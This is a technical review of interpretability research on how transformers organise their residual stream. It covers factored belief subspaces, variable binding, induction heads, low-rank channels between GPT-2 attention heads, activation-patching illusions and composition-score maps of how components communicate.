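Shai and colleagues also tested whether each process has its own dimensions, since a low count doesn't establish this. They varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four sequences fixed, and found the main directions in which the residual stream changed. Before training, varying any of the five processes changed the stream in largely the same directions. After training, the dimensions for each process added up to 14, and all five processes together spanned 12, so they shared few dimensions. Much of the excess over 10 came from the Bloch Walks, which took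 up to four dimensions each.

The near match between 14 and 12 is mainly evidence that the subspaces are separate, though Shai and colleagues interpret it as approximate orthogonality. Two planes that meet only at a point span four dimensions whatever the angle between them. The researchers also measured angles, averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces in each pair of processes. In the first two components, this overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs. Random planes would overlap by only 2/120, or about 0.017, but these overlapped substantially at the start, so it was training that separated them.

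The separation begins in the embedding matrix, before any layer runs. After training, this matrix has about 12 non-negligible singular values. Recording the five symbols separately takes 12 dimensions, two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process. Most of the other measurements come from the stream after the last layer, so they don't establish that a belief stays in the same subspace throughout the network.

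Within each subspace, the trained model places contexts close together if they lead to similar predictions, so the layout differs from Tracr's one-hot code. The angles within a subspace carry information, even where the subspaces are nearly orthogonal to each other.

### When separate beliefs cost accuracy

Shai and colleagues also had the symbol from one process set the parameters of the next. This arrangement still satisfies conditional independence, and the count again fell to about 10.

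They then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token contains a symbol that is very unlikely for one process, the whole token is probably noise, so its other four symbols are also weaker evidence. This makes the beliefs about different processes correlated, and the factored code discards the correlation.

At every noise level up to 50 percent, the models' representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, they stayed close to the factored code. With 10 percent or more, they later expanded into more dimensions and the models predicted better, but the variance was still distributed more like the factored code's than the joint code's.

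Shai and colleagues conclude from this that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring. They may be right, but a more general explanation is possible. The separate beliefs account for most of what a model can predict and the correlations refine those predictions, so any learner that picks up the most useful information first would learn them in the same order. Counting dimensions also can't confirm that the early code in the noisy runs consisted of five separate subspaces. The tendency isn't unique to transformers either. Simple recurrent networks with 32 dimensions also used about 10 of them, although larger networks spread their beliefs over more (about 16 in a network with 64 dimensions).

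### Beliefs about interacting agents

None of these measurements shows that later computation uses the subspaces. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with interventions, using data from two agents in a loop, each taking the other's output as its input. The paper also proved that the factored code remains lossless in such a loop if the tokens include both agents' outputs, because all the influence between the agents is then visible.

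Linear probes recovered both agents' beliefs almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence and compared the model's predictions with those of an ideal observer with the same altered belief. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the unedited model's predictions and the ideal observer's. The ideal predictions covered both agents' outputs, so an edit that also disturbed the second belief would have scored worse. This is direct evidence that the model represents the two beliefs separately, although the same method worked less well for some other processes.

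The savings from factoring grow quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, two to five agents passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent adds 8 dimensions to the factored code but multiplies the size of the joint code by about 9, so five agents need 40 dimensions in the factored code and 59,048 in the joint code. Beliefs vary more in some dimensions than in others, so 124 components account for 95 percent of the joint code's variance. The trained model used about one eleventh as many. With three or more agents, its count was within one component of the factored code's.

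Hiding one agent's outputs from the model weakens this separation. In a separate set of processes, the ideal beliefs occupied 8 dimensions when everything was visible to the model and about 22 when it wasn't. The trained models used an average of 16 dimensions in the first case and 27 in the second, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The separation therefore depends on the tokens revealing how the hidden variables interact. Ordinary text reveals much less about the processes behind it than these sequences do, which is a reason to expect less separation in language models.

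### Following a chain of variable assignments

Beliefs about random processes have little in common with the variables of a computer program. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied program variables more directly in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, training a transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as b = 8 or q = b, followed by a query for the value of one variable. Finding the answer takes one to four steps. For example, if b = 8, q = b and z = q, a query for z leads to q, then to b, then to 8. Other assignments form chains irrelevant to the query.

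The model has 12 layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream. It learned the task in three phases:

- For the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 percent of the time.
- Between steps 1,200 and 14,000 it relied on shortcuts, mostly giving the digit from the first or second line. These were right surprisingly often, because long chains tend to start near the top, and accuracy reached 56 percent.
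- A general method then developed, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9 percent.

Wu and colleagues traced this method by replacing the stream's state, at one position and layer at a time, with its state from a run on a program whose chain starts with a different digit. In the example, the value starts at the token 8. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy it to the b in q = b, and heads in the next layers copy it to the q in z = q. It then reaches the z in the query and, after that, the last token, where the model gives its answer. One head in layer 8 copies the value both to the q in z = q and to the z in the query, which suggests that the value has the same format at different positions.

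This mechanism generalizes well. The model stays accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer is not on the first line, and it can follow chains of up to 13 steps when the answer is on neither of the first two lines. But training did not remove the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on that line, its value often goes directly to the final token after the first layer, and accuracy drops sharply on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. The trained model therefore combines a general procedure with a shortcut that no compiler would include. The tracing is also incomplete, because in four-step programs the patching signal disappears after the second token in the chain, even though the model answers correctly.

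### Is the stream an addressable memory?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as addressable memory. An address in that memory could be a token position, since each position has its own vector, or a subspace within a vector. In principle, the model could give every variable its own subspace and keep the whole program state in one vector. One-hot codes for 26 variables, each holding one of ten digits, would take 260 of the stream's 512 dimensions.

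The model does not appear to give each variable its own subspace. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current value of every variable from the vector at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for only 31 percent of the assigned variables and the complete program state in 9 percent of cases. Information about different variables is spread over different token positions.

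Within each position, small subspaces mostly determine how the model reads the digit and the variable name. Wu and colleagues took the vectors entering layer 6 at the right-hand side of the assignments and reduced them to 256 principal components. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for using many components. Ten components were enough to identify the digit on the right-hand side, and 26 were enough to identify the variable name on the left. Swapping only the ten digit components with those from another program changed the answer as intended 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the 26 name components did so 87 percent of the time.

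The memory therefore resembles a table in which each assignment's token position is a row and the subspaces for name and value are columns. The variables b and q share one set of dimensions for their names and another for their values, so neither has its own subspace, and the model distinguishes them by position. A head can find the right row by comparing names and then copy the value. The model thus locates variables mostly by position and content, and uses subspaces to separate the kinds of information stored at each position.

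This resembles a compiled layout, because a RASP variable also holds one value at each position, and Tracr gives it the same block throughout the text. A RASP program for this task would probably have one variable for names, which could hold b or q, and another for values.

The swaps provide less evidence about the other layout properties. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so choosing two sets of them can't reveal the angle between the model's own subspaces for names and values. The numbers 10 and 26 match the counts of digits and letters, as in a one-hot code, but they may partly reflect the strength of the classifier's penalty. The success rates measure whether each swap had its intended effect, but not whether it left the other variable unchanged. Since the components come from a single depth, the swaps don't test whether a variable's location stays fixed across depths.

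### Four subspaces in an induction head

Induction heads also look things up by content. When A B has appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, they predict B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports this mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. The first head copies A to the position of B. At the later A, the second head attends to the position with the copied A and retrieves the B there.

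Only four subspaces of the residual stream are active in this model. The first contains the token and position embeddings. The second contains what the first head copies from these embeddings, and the third contains what the second head copies from them. The fourth contains what the second head copies from the first head's output. With 32 tokens and 32 positions, each subspace has up to 64 dimensions.

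The number four follows from the architecture, whatever the weights are. A head can only apply a linear map to information already in the stream, so each route through the heads leads to one subspace. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the general count as (H + 1)ᴸ routes for L layers with H heads each, which is 2² = 4 for two layers of one head. The variable-binding model has 12 layers of eight heads, which gives 9¹², or about 282 billion, routes. Most may carry almost nothing, but they can't all have separate subspaces in a 512-dimensional stream.

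Training does determine which subspaces each component reads. Muşat and colleagues computed how strongly each component responds to every token and position in each subspace. The first head responds mainly to positions, and so attends to the previous token. The second compares the current token with the tokens that the first head copied. The output layer reads the token that the second head retrieved. In each case, one block of the weights dominates, with some noise elsewhere. This is good evidence of restricted access, because other information was available and the components made little use of it.

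Muşat and colleagues also studied a reduced model that appends each head's output to the stream instead of adding it, so every output has its own slot by design. They proved that, with all weights starting at zero and sufficiently symmetric data, the weights can vary in only 19 dimensions during training. In experiments, only three of these grew large, one for each link in the induction mechanism, and training just those three gave almost the same learning curve. So gradient descent can find very sparse connections once storage is separate, but the reduced model can't show whether gradient descent would also create that separation. Pretrained language models also have induction heads, but many more of their components share the same stream.

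### Readers and writers in grokking

A component that reads from the residual stream can also align with one that writes to it for reasons that have little to do with program-like design. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* describes a one-layer transformer, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and no normalization, that learned to add numbers modulo 97. The model memorized its training examples within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to generalize, a delay known as grokking.

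During the transition, the model came to depend on fewer directions. Three thousand steps before it generalized, each of the main weight matrices needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10 percent of their original values. By the end, each needed 8 to 13. The final embedding represents numbers mostly as waves of about four frequencies, each with one direction for a sine and one for a cosine, so it uses about eight dimensions. As in the factored models, training produced a compact code even though the model had ample space. Unlike them, this model first memorized with a solution that used more directions, and only later became compact. Capping the embedding's rank from the start didn't help, and 15 of 20 capped runs failed to generalize.

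The close alignment between attention output and MLP input (a mean cosine of 0.923, against 0.248 by chance) doesn't depend on the model generalizing. Gradient descent changes the MLP's reading weights only along the vectors the MLP receives, which in this model are the attention output plus a constant. Weight decay shrinks the rest of the initial weights to about 2 percent of their original size by step 4,000 in the main runs. The MLP would therefore align with the attention layer even if that layer wrote memorized clutter instead of clean variables.

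### Room to spare

All these models had far more dimensions than their tasks required. The factored code needs 10 dimensions in a stream of 120 or 480, and the components for names and values number at most 36 in a stream of 512. Keeping variables at right angles therefore leaves plenty of dimensions to spare. Shai and colleagues suggest that large models would be under even greater pressure to factor, because a joint code for many variables would be impossibly large. That is a good argument against the joint code, but it doesn't imply orthogonality. A 512-dimensional stream has room for at most 256 planes at right angles, so if more variables than that each needed a plane, some planes would have to overlap. The five processes are also active at every token, whereas variables that matter only occasionally can share dimensions with less interference.

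The methods also depend on knowing the answer in advance. Varying one process at a time requires control over the process that generates the data, and fitting a map to belief states requires knowing the correct beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues say the next step towards testing pretrained models is to find beliefs without this knowledge. They add that one process can have several valid factorizations, and that it is still unknown which of them a transformer would learn. A researcher who tested only one factorization could find a poor match even if the model had separated its variables according to another.

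## Do attention heads pass signals to each other through low-rank channels?

The small models in the previous section had far more dimensions than they needed, and their designers knew which variables to look for. A pretrained language model has neither advantage. One way to start is to take two attention heads known to work together and measure how many dimensions of the residual stream their signal takes up.

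### Low rank comes with the architecture

A head in GPT-2 small, even one with random weights, can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values can each read from at most 64. This limit is therefore no evidence that training has allocated the stream. A channel between two heads is evidence of allocation only if it uses far fewer than 64 dimensions and one head writes to the same dimensions that the other reads.

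Low rank can also come from the text a model processes. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compares the query-key weights of every head in five models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with the attention those heads compute on real text. In the three models whose heads have a width of 128, the typical head's weights needed 66 to 75 directions to account for most of their variance, but its attention on a given text needed only 10 or 11. A signal may therefore look low-dimensional partly because of the prompts used to measure it.

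### Three ways for one head to feed another

Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. Query composition changes the query that the later head compares with each position's key, key composition changes those keys, and value composition changes what the head copies. Induction heads rely on key composition, because they match the current token against tokens that an earlier head has copied one position forward.

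GPT-2 small uses the other two kinds to complete "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and others mapped the heads involved. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 marks the second "John" as a repeat. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read that mark through their values and move it to the last position. Their output changes the query of a mover head in layer 9, so that head attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

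The composition score, ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖), applies to query, key and value composition. W is the earlier head's output-value matrix. R is the later head's query-key matrix for query and key composition, and its output-value matrix for value composition. The score can easily miss a narrow channel. Suppose two heads in a 768-dimensional stream each have 64 equally strong directions, share exactly one of them, and otherwise overlap only by chance. The shared direction raises the expected score only from 0.036 to 0.039. If we instead split W into 64 parts, one per direction, and score each against R, the shared part scores 1/√64 = 0.125 and the others stay near 0.036.

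*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes an alternative measure based on principal angles, which ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. This removes one source of noise, but a single shared direction would still be only one of 64 directions.

### A one-dimensional signal in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of name-completion heads that demonstrably interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The interactions were much clearer after they used singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part each, and the duplicate-token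 head had two.

To test whether these parts matter, Merullo and colleagues measured an inhibition score, the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring part of one inhibition head usually lowered the score by 7 to 14 percent, although one of the four heads made little difference. The drop is small partly because the other heads still carry the signal. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring part of each head and deleted the other 63, the score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they kept only the part with the largest gain, it fell to 0.04. The channel is therefore distinct from each head's strongest output. It accounts for a little under half of the effect, and the rest must travel along other directions.

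One experiment replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the single direction that its top part writes. With one sign, the mover head avoided the first name, and with the opposite sign it avoided the second, whatever the names were. Doing the same with random heads or other parts of the same heads had no such effect. The replacement bypasses the head's own attention, so the direction itself must be enough to convey which position to avoid. As in the variable-binding model, the signal encodes a position in the text rather than the content at that position.

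This is close to a numerical variable in Tracr. A layer-3 head writes the duplicate-token signal and heads in layers 7 and 8 read it from the same position, so that signal also has a stable location for several layers. But several heads write the inhibition signal, whereas a compiled variable has one writer.

Merullo and colleagues found no such channel for key composition. When they examined a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, no part stood out. This is probably because an induction head has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens, which would be hard to do along one or two directions, whereas the inhibition signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second. If so, narrow channels may be typical of simple control signals and rare for content. The study began with heads already known to interact, so it can't establish how common these channels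 are. Wang's census, in the next section, covers all components and so doesn't depend on that choice.

### A list index with limited room

The same heads also handle more than two candidates. In a task that Merullo and colleagues call Laundry List, the prompt names 3 to 20 objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Varying a single inhibition direction could steer the mover head only to the first or last object, so the researchers combined three of these directions and tried every point on a grid in the resulting three-dimensional space.

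The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. With three objects, the regions were large and clean. Each additional object added a wedge-shaped region and shrank the others, and at around nine or ten objects the regions began to break up. The model's accuracy also falls as lists grow, and Merullo and colleagues attribute part of this drop to crowding in the space.

To test the idea, they placed the signal in the region for the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and to about 51 percent with eight, which is roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Because the intervention used the correct answer to choose the region, the gain shows that the mover head can use a correct index and that GPT-2 often fails to compute one. The gain is weaker evidence that crowding causes the errors.

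A compiler would give ten list positions ten orthogonal dimensions or space them evenly along one. GPT-2's arrangement is somewhere in between. The positions share a small space, and each added position leaves less room for the others. A variable can therefore be separate from other variables even when its own values overlap heavily.

### Channels in other models

Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, with one inhibition head and one dominant part. The weight-based method is harder to extend to newer models because many of them use rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single query-key matrix applies to every pair of tokens.

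*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a toy model to study why a head's singular directions should correspond to anything meaningful. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one axis. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. Those two features became orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions, and the head's top singular directions aligned with the two features.

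Two pressures produce this result. The head does best when it responds only to its two features, so its singular directions turn towards them. The toy model must also reconstruct every feature from the stored vector, which penalizes interference and pushes the other features away from those directions. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 40 features that the head needed aligned with its singular directions. Similarly, in the compressed Tracr model, important variables got dimensions nearly to themselves and the rest overlapped. A language model has no explicit reconstruction penalty, so the second pressure may be weaker there.

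Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens is a sum with one term for each singular direction:

r·Ωs = Σ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

Here r and s are the stream vectors at the two positions, Ω is the query-key matrix, uₖ and vₖ are its singular directions, and σₖ is the gain. If features line up with singular directions, only a few terms should matter for any pair of positions. In Pythia-160M on the name task, 1 to 4 terms typically accounted for each involved head's preference for the attended token. The sparsity disappeared when the singular directions were randomly rotated and the gains were kept the same, and the biggest terms often came from the smallest gains, so a few dominant gains can't explain the sparsity. The count is probably an underestimate, because terms can be negative, and a few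 large positive terms can reach the total while the others cancel out.

Other studies add causal evidence. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports that low-dimensional signals between GPT-2's heads affect its performance on the name task. According to Franco and colleagues, *Beyond Components* (2025) found that a single head can run several independent computations along different singular directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes how to trace the signals that make one head attend to one token on one prompt, and many of these signals fit a short verbal description. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) instead began with interventions to find subspaces that carry the answer in a belief-tracking task, then checked which heads' weights read from those subspaces. The heads that read from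 them most strongly were in the later layers, as the proposed mechanism requires.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) cover the widest range of models in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, with ten from BERT-Base to OLMo 3-32B. They found that the directions heads read when copying respond more strongly to words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", than to words like "he". This complicates the idea of one variable per direction, because a head can have well-defined read directions that respond to something as broad as how informative a word is. Detailed evidence for channels between specific heads still comes mostly from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

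### How a patch can create the signal it finds

Much of this evidence relies on the inference that if changing a subspace changes the behaviour, the model must keep the variable there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this inference can fail even in a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

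Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Suppose we instead patch the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, entirely because of the first unit. Patching in this difference adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is again correct, although neither unit we changed carries the signal in normal operation, because the patch transfers information from the first unit, which the output ignores, to the second, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

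MLP blocks provide good conditions for this. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the name-position signal in the layer 8 neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer. The layer 8 MLP lies between the inhibition and mover heads but contributes little to the task. They patched along each direction, then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that later computation doesn't use (for the stream, the part that the mover heads' queries don't read). They also patched the whole state. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, with the share of answers that flipped in brackets. A reduction above 100 percent means the preference reversed on average.

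| Patch | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Without the ignored part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The neuron direction loses most of its effect when its ignored part is removed, and patching all the neurons is slightly worse than patching none. The residual stream direction largely keeps its effect. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.04 by chance. The inhibition heads also write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching the residual stream, since every update at a position must pass through it.

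Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even a correct answer would fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious place for the signal. But the output stays the same when the third unit rises by twice as much as the second falls, and the direction (0, 0, 1) has a large component along that change, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching only the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the third unit counts as an illusion too. They add that a flip rate of 4 percent is better read as a failure to find anything, and that what Makelov's team calls an illusion is just a fact about distributed representations.

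The counterexample is correct, so losing the ignored part can't by itself prove a direction spurious. But Makelov and colleagues have a better argument. They replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction with a strong effect. Since such a direction exists whatever the weights are, it can't be evidence of what the MLP learned in training.

The reply also reports that intervening on one direction in the stream after layer 8 flipped about 70 percent of answers. No direction within any single head of that layer flipped any, and the two most important heads together flipped less than 20 percent. Flip rates miss partial contributions, so each head may still supply some of the signal. Many heads seem to write name position to the same place in the stream.

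The channels in *Talking Heads* are less susceptible to the illusion because Merullo and colleagues took their directions from the weights rather than optimizing them to change the answer. Patching those directions cut the preference for the correct name by 97.5 percent and flipped 35 percent of answers. This is a large effect, but the learned stream direction in the table flipped more than twice as many answers.

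### When a part does more than the whole

Even the stream direction in the table is odd, because patching it changes the output more than replacing the entire state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, showed that this is common and explained why. If we split a state into orthogonal parts, then to a first approximation the effects of patching each part sum to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the table, the rest of the stream would have to contribute about −17 points.

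Training objectives that reward larger effects select for such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of swapping the entire input. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess at that site by changing only the objective, so that the search tried to match the effect of swapping the whole input instead of maximizing its own. Deeper inside the networks, directions learned with the usual objective also had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that a subspace belongs to one variable, and the effect of copying the whole state at the same place is a natural baseline.

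### Finding the right subspace when the answer is known

A compiled transformer allows a cleaner test, because the compiler specifies where each variable is. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, used Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". At each of four intermediate steps, he recorded how the outputs changed when he deleted the true pair of directions for a variable. He then measured how well other pairs could reproduce those changes. For each of these pairs, he strengthened or weakened the two directions independently, fitting the amounts on some inputs and testing them on others.

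The true pair had the lowest error every time, at essentially zero, while the directions for other variables had errors of at least 67 percent. Among 500 random pairs for each step, the best had an error between 0.9 and 5.8 percent, and the typical error was near 60 percent. In a noiseless compiled model, an error of 0.9 percent is clearly worse than the true pair's, but in a trained model it would probably be mistaken for success.

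The method failed in two other conditions. At the final output of both programs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the true one. When Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions freely, at least 99.8 percent of random subspaces tied with the true one at three of the four intermediate steps. Mixing adds only two adjustable numbers, but that was enough to make almost any subspace appear to store the variable. Distributed alignment search has far more freedom, since it can choose the directions themselves. Composition scores have an advantage here because they identify a direction before anyone tests its effect on behaviour.

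## Is the stream as a whole divided up among heads and neurons?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each can write to 64 dimensions of the residual stream. Giving every head its own dimensions would take 9,216, but the stream has only 768. The model also has 36,864 neurons that each write along one direction. For all the heads and neurons to have separate dimensions, the stream would need to be 60 times as large. This ratio is higher in deeper models, and is 160 for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

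Every component cannot have its own exclusive slot in the stream, but every variable conceivably could, because hundreds of neurons could write to the same variable and a head need not use all 64 of its dimensions. It is not yet settled whether components share the stream at random or in some orderly way.

Together, the heads of a single layer can typically write to exactly as many dimensions as the stream has, so they have just enough room to write to separate subspaces, but they may not do so. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of each layer's combined attention output, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those with little variation. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, it was only about 60 percent of the stream's width, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and for the stream itself.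 The researchers suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap. That is plausible, but heads with orthogonal write subspaces would also produce a low effective rank if some wrote much more strongly than others.

### Scoring every possible connection

Wang looked for order in the whole model by scoring every pair of components in which one could feed the other. The resulting communication map covers heads, neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices, which makes about 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B. The score is the composition score, whose square averages 1/d by chance. An equivalent formula shows what it measures:

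C² = Σ pₖqₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared gain that falls on its k-th input direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's squared gain that falls on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. A pair scores high only if the writer's strongest outputs line up with the reader's strongest inputs.

The amount that scores vary around 1/d by chance depends on how evenly the two components spread their gain. Wang derived the exact variance and used it to express each squared score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below chance. Before training, 2 to 3 percent of head pairs have a z-score of 2 or higher, and about as many have one of −2 or lower. After training, these two groups together make up 70 to 89 percent of head pairs, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage in each group for each kind of composition.

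| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Wang calls the pairs below chance "avoidant" because their subspaces are closer to orthogonal than random ones would be. Avoidance is most common in value composition, where a later head copies something an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that value composition was rare in their small attention-only models, and nobody has explained why. Crowding alone probably doesn't explain avoidance, because the largest GPT-2 and Pythia models have more writers per dimension than the smallest but a smaller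 share of avoidant pairs.

The pattern also varies by layer. In GPT-2 small, heads and neurons at every depth read the token embedding more than chance, so that information is available throughout the model. The position embedding looks more like a reserved region, since the heads in layers 1 and 2 read it and almost all other heads avoid it. Heads in layer 0 avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but align with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding, as if they stored information for the end of the network.

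However, more than one head writes position information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that five GPT-2 heads that write position share a few channels heavily, while each also has private channels. Two of these heads had an overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.004 expected by chance.

### Alignment comes first, avoidance later

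Pythia's public checkpoints show when this structure develops. After 1,000 training steps, 61 percent of key pairs and 73 percent of query pairs in Pythia-160M were already above chance, and none were below. The avoidant share of value pairs rose from 7 percent at step 1,000 to 45 percent at step 4,000, and reached 63 percent by the end of training. In Pythia-2.8B, that share was zero at step 1,000 and 9 percent at step 4,000, but eventually reached 50 percent.

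The early alignment may simply reflect how gradient descent works. As in the grokking model, updates to a reading matrix lie along the vectors it receives, so they tend to favour the directions in which those vectors vary most. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested this by comparing 14 fine-tuned models with their base models. The share of the change to the query and key matrices that lay in the 50 main directions of the activations was about twice what would be expected by chance. In the last part of Pythia-410M's pretraining, it was 3.3 times the chance level.

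Even twice the random share is only 2.4 percent of the total change in a 4,096-dimensional stream. These measurements also come from late in training, so they support the mechanism but do not show that it produced the alignment in the first thousand steps.

### Does avoidance amount to allocation?

Some avoidance follows arithmetically from alignment. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and a head reads equally from the first two. Its squared score is 1/2 with a writer that uses the same two dimensions equally, and 0 with a writer that uses the other two. These scores average 1/4, the chance value. In general, a reader's squared scores against any full set of orthogonal directions in a d-dimensional stream average exactly 1/d, so a head that scores above 1/d with some directions must score below it with others.

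That can't be the whole explanation, because at step 1,000 most key and query pairs were above chance and none were below. This could happen if nearly all heads read from and wrote to the same part of the stream. Avoidance would then mean that the heads later spread out into different parts, which is a step towards allocation.

The separation is small, though, and the z-scores make it look larger than it is. Wang calculated that perfect orthogonality would give a z-score of −36 for one pair of heads in layers 4 and 8 of GPT-2 small. The median avoidant pair in this model had a z-score of −8 for keys and −10 for values. If those pairs have a similar spread, their squared scores are about 78 percent of the chance level for keys and 72 percent for values. For heads that concentrate on fewer directions, the same z-score would mean a larger drop. In a Tracr model, by contrast, a component scores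 exactly zero with any variable it isn't supposed to read.

Avoidance is also a broad tendency rather than a property of particular pairs. When Wang compared each connection with others of the same kind and the same distance in layers, only 28 of the 9,504 value connections in GPT-2 small showed unusually strong avoidance, and almost none of the key and query connections did.

Allocation would also require writers to use separate parts of the stream, which scores between writers and readers don't test. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares matrices of the same type in GPT-2 small, such as outputs with outputs and queries with queries. In about 81 percent of comparisons, two heads with the same role in the name-completion circuit overlapped more than two heads without a shared role. Any division of the stream therefore seems to be partly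 by function, with several heads sharing a region. The paper cautions against using comparison with random subspaces as a strict significance test, because even the pairing closest to random differs noticeably from that baseline.

Like all evidence from weights, the map shows which channels are possible but not whether the model uses them. Two well-aligned heads may exchange nothing if the later one never attends to positions where the earlier one has written something useful. Strong avoidance wouldn't prove that two heads don't interact either, because an overall score can miss a narrow channel like the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small.

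### Wires between neurons, communities of heads

Most pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small overlap about as much as expected by chance. Among roughly 623 million pairs, however, Wang found 2,066 in which the cosine between one neuron's write direction and a later neuron's read direction had an absolute value of at least 0.5. No such pairs would be expected by chance. These "wires" are even rarer in Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs.

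Some evidence suggests that the wires carry signals. On ordinary text, the activations of wired pairs of neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons could also correlate because they respond to the same input, and nobody has cut the wires to see what changes.

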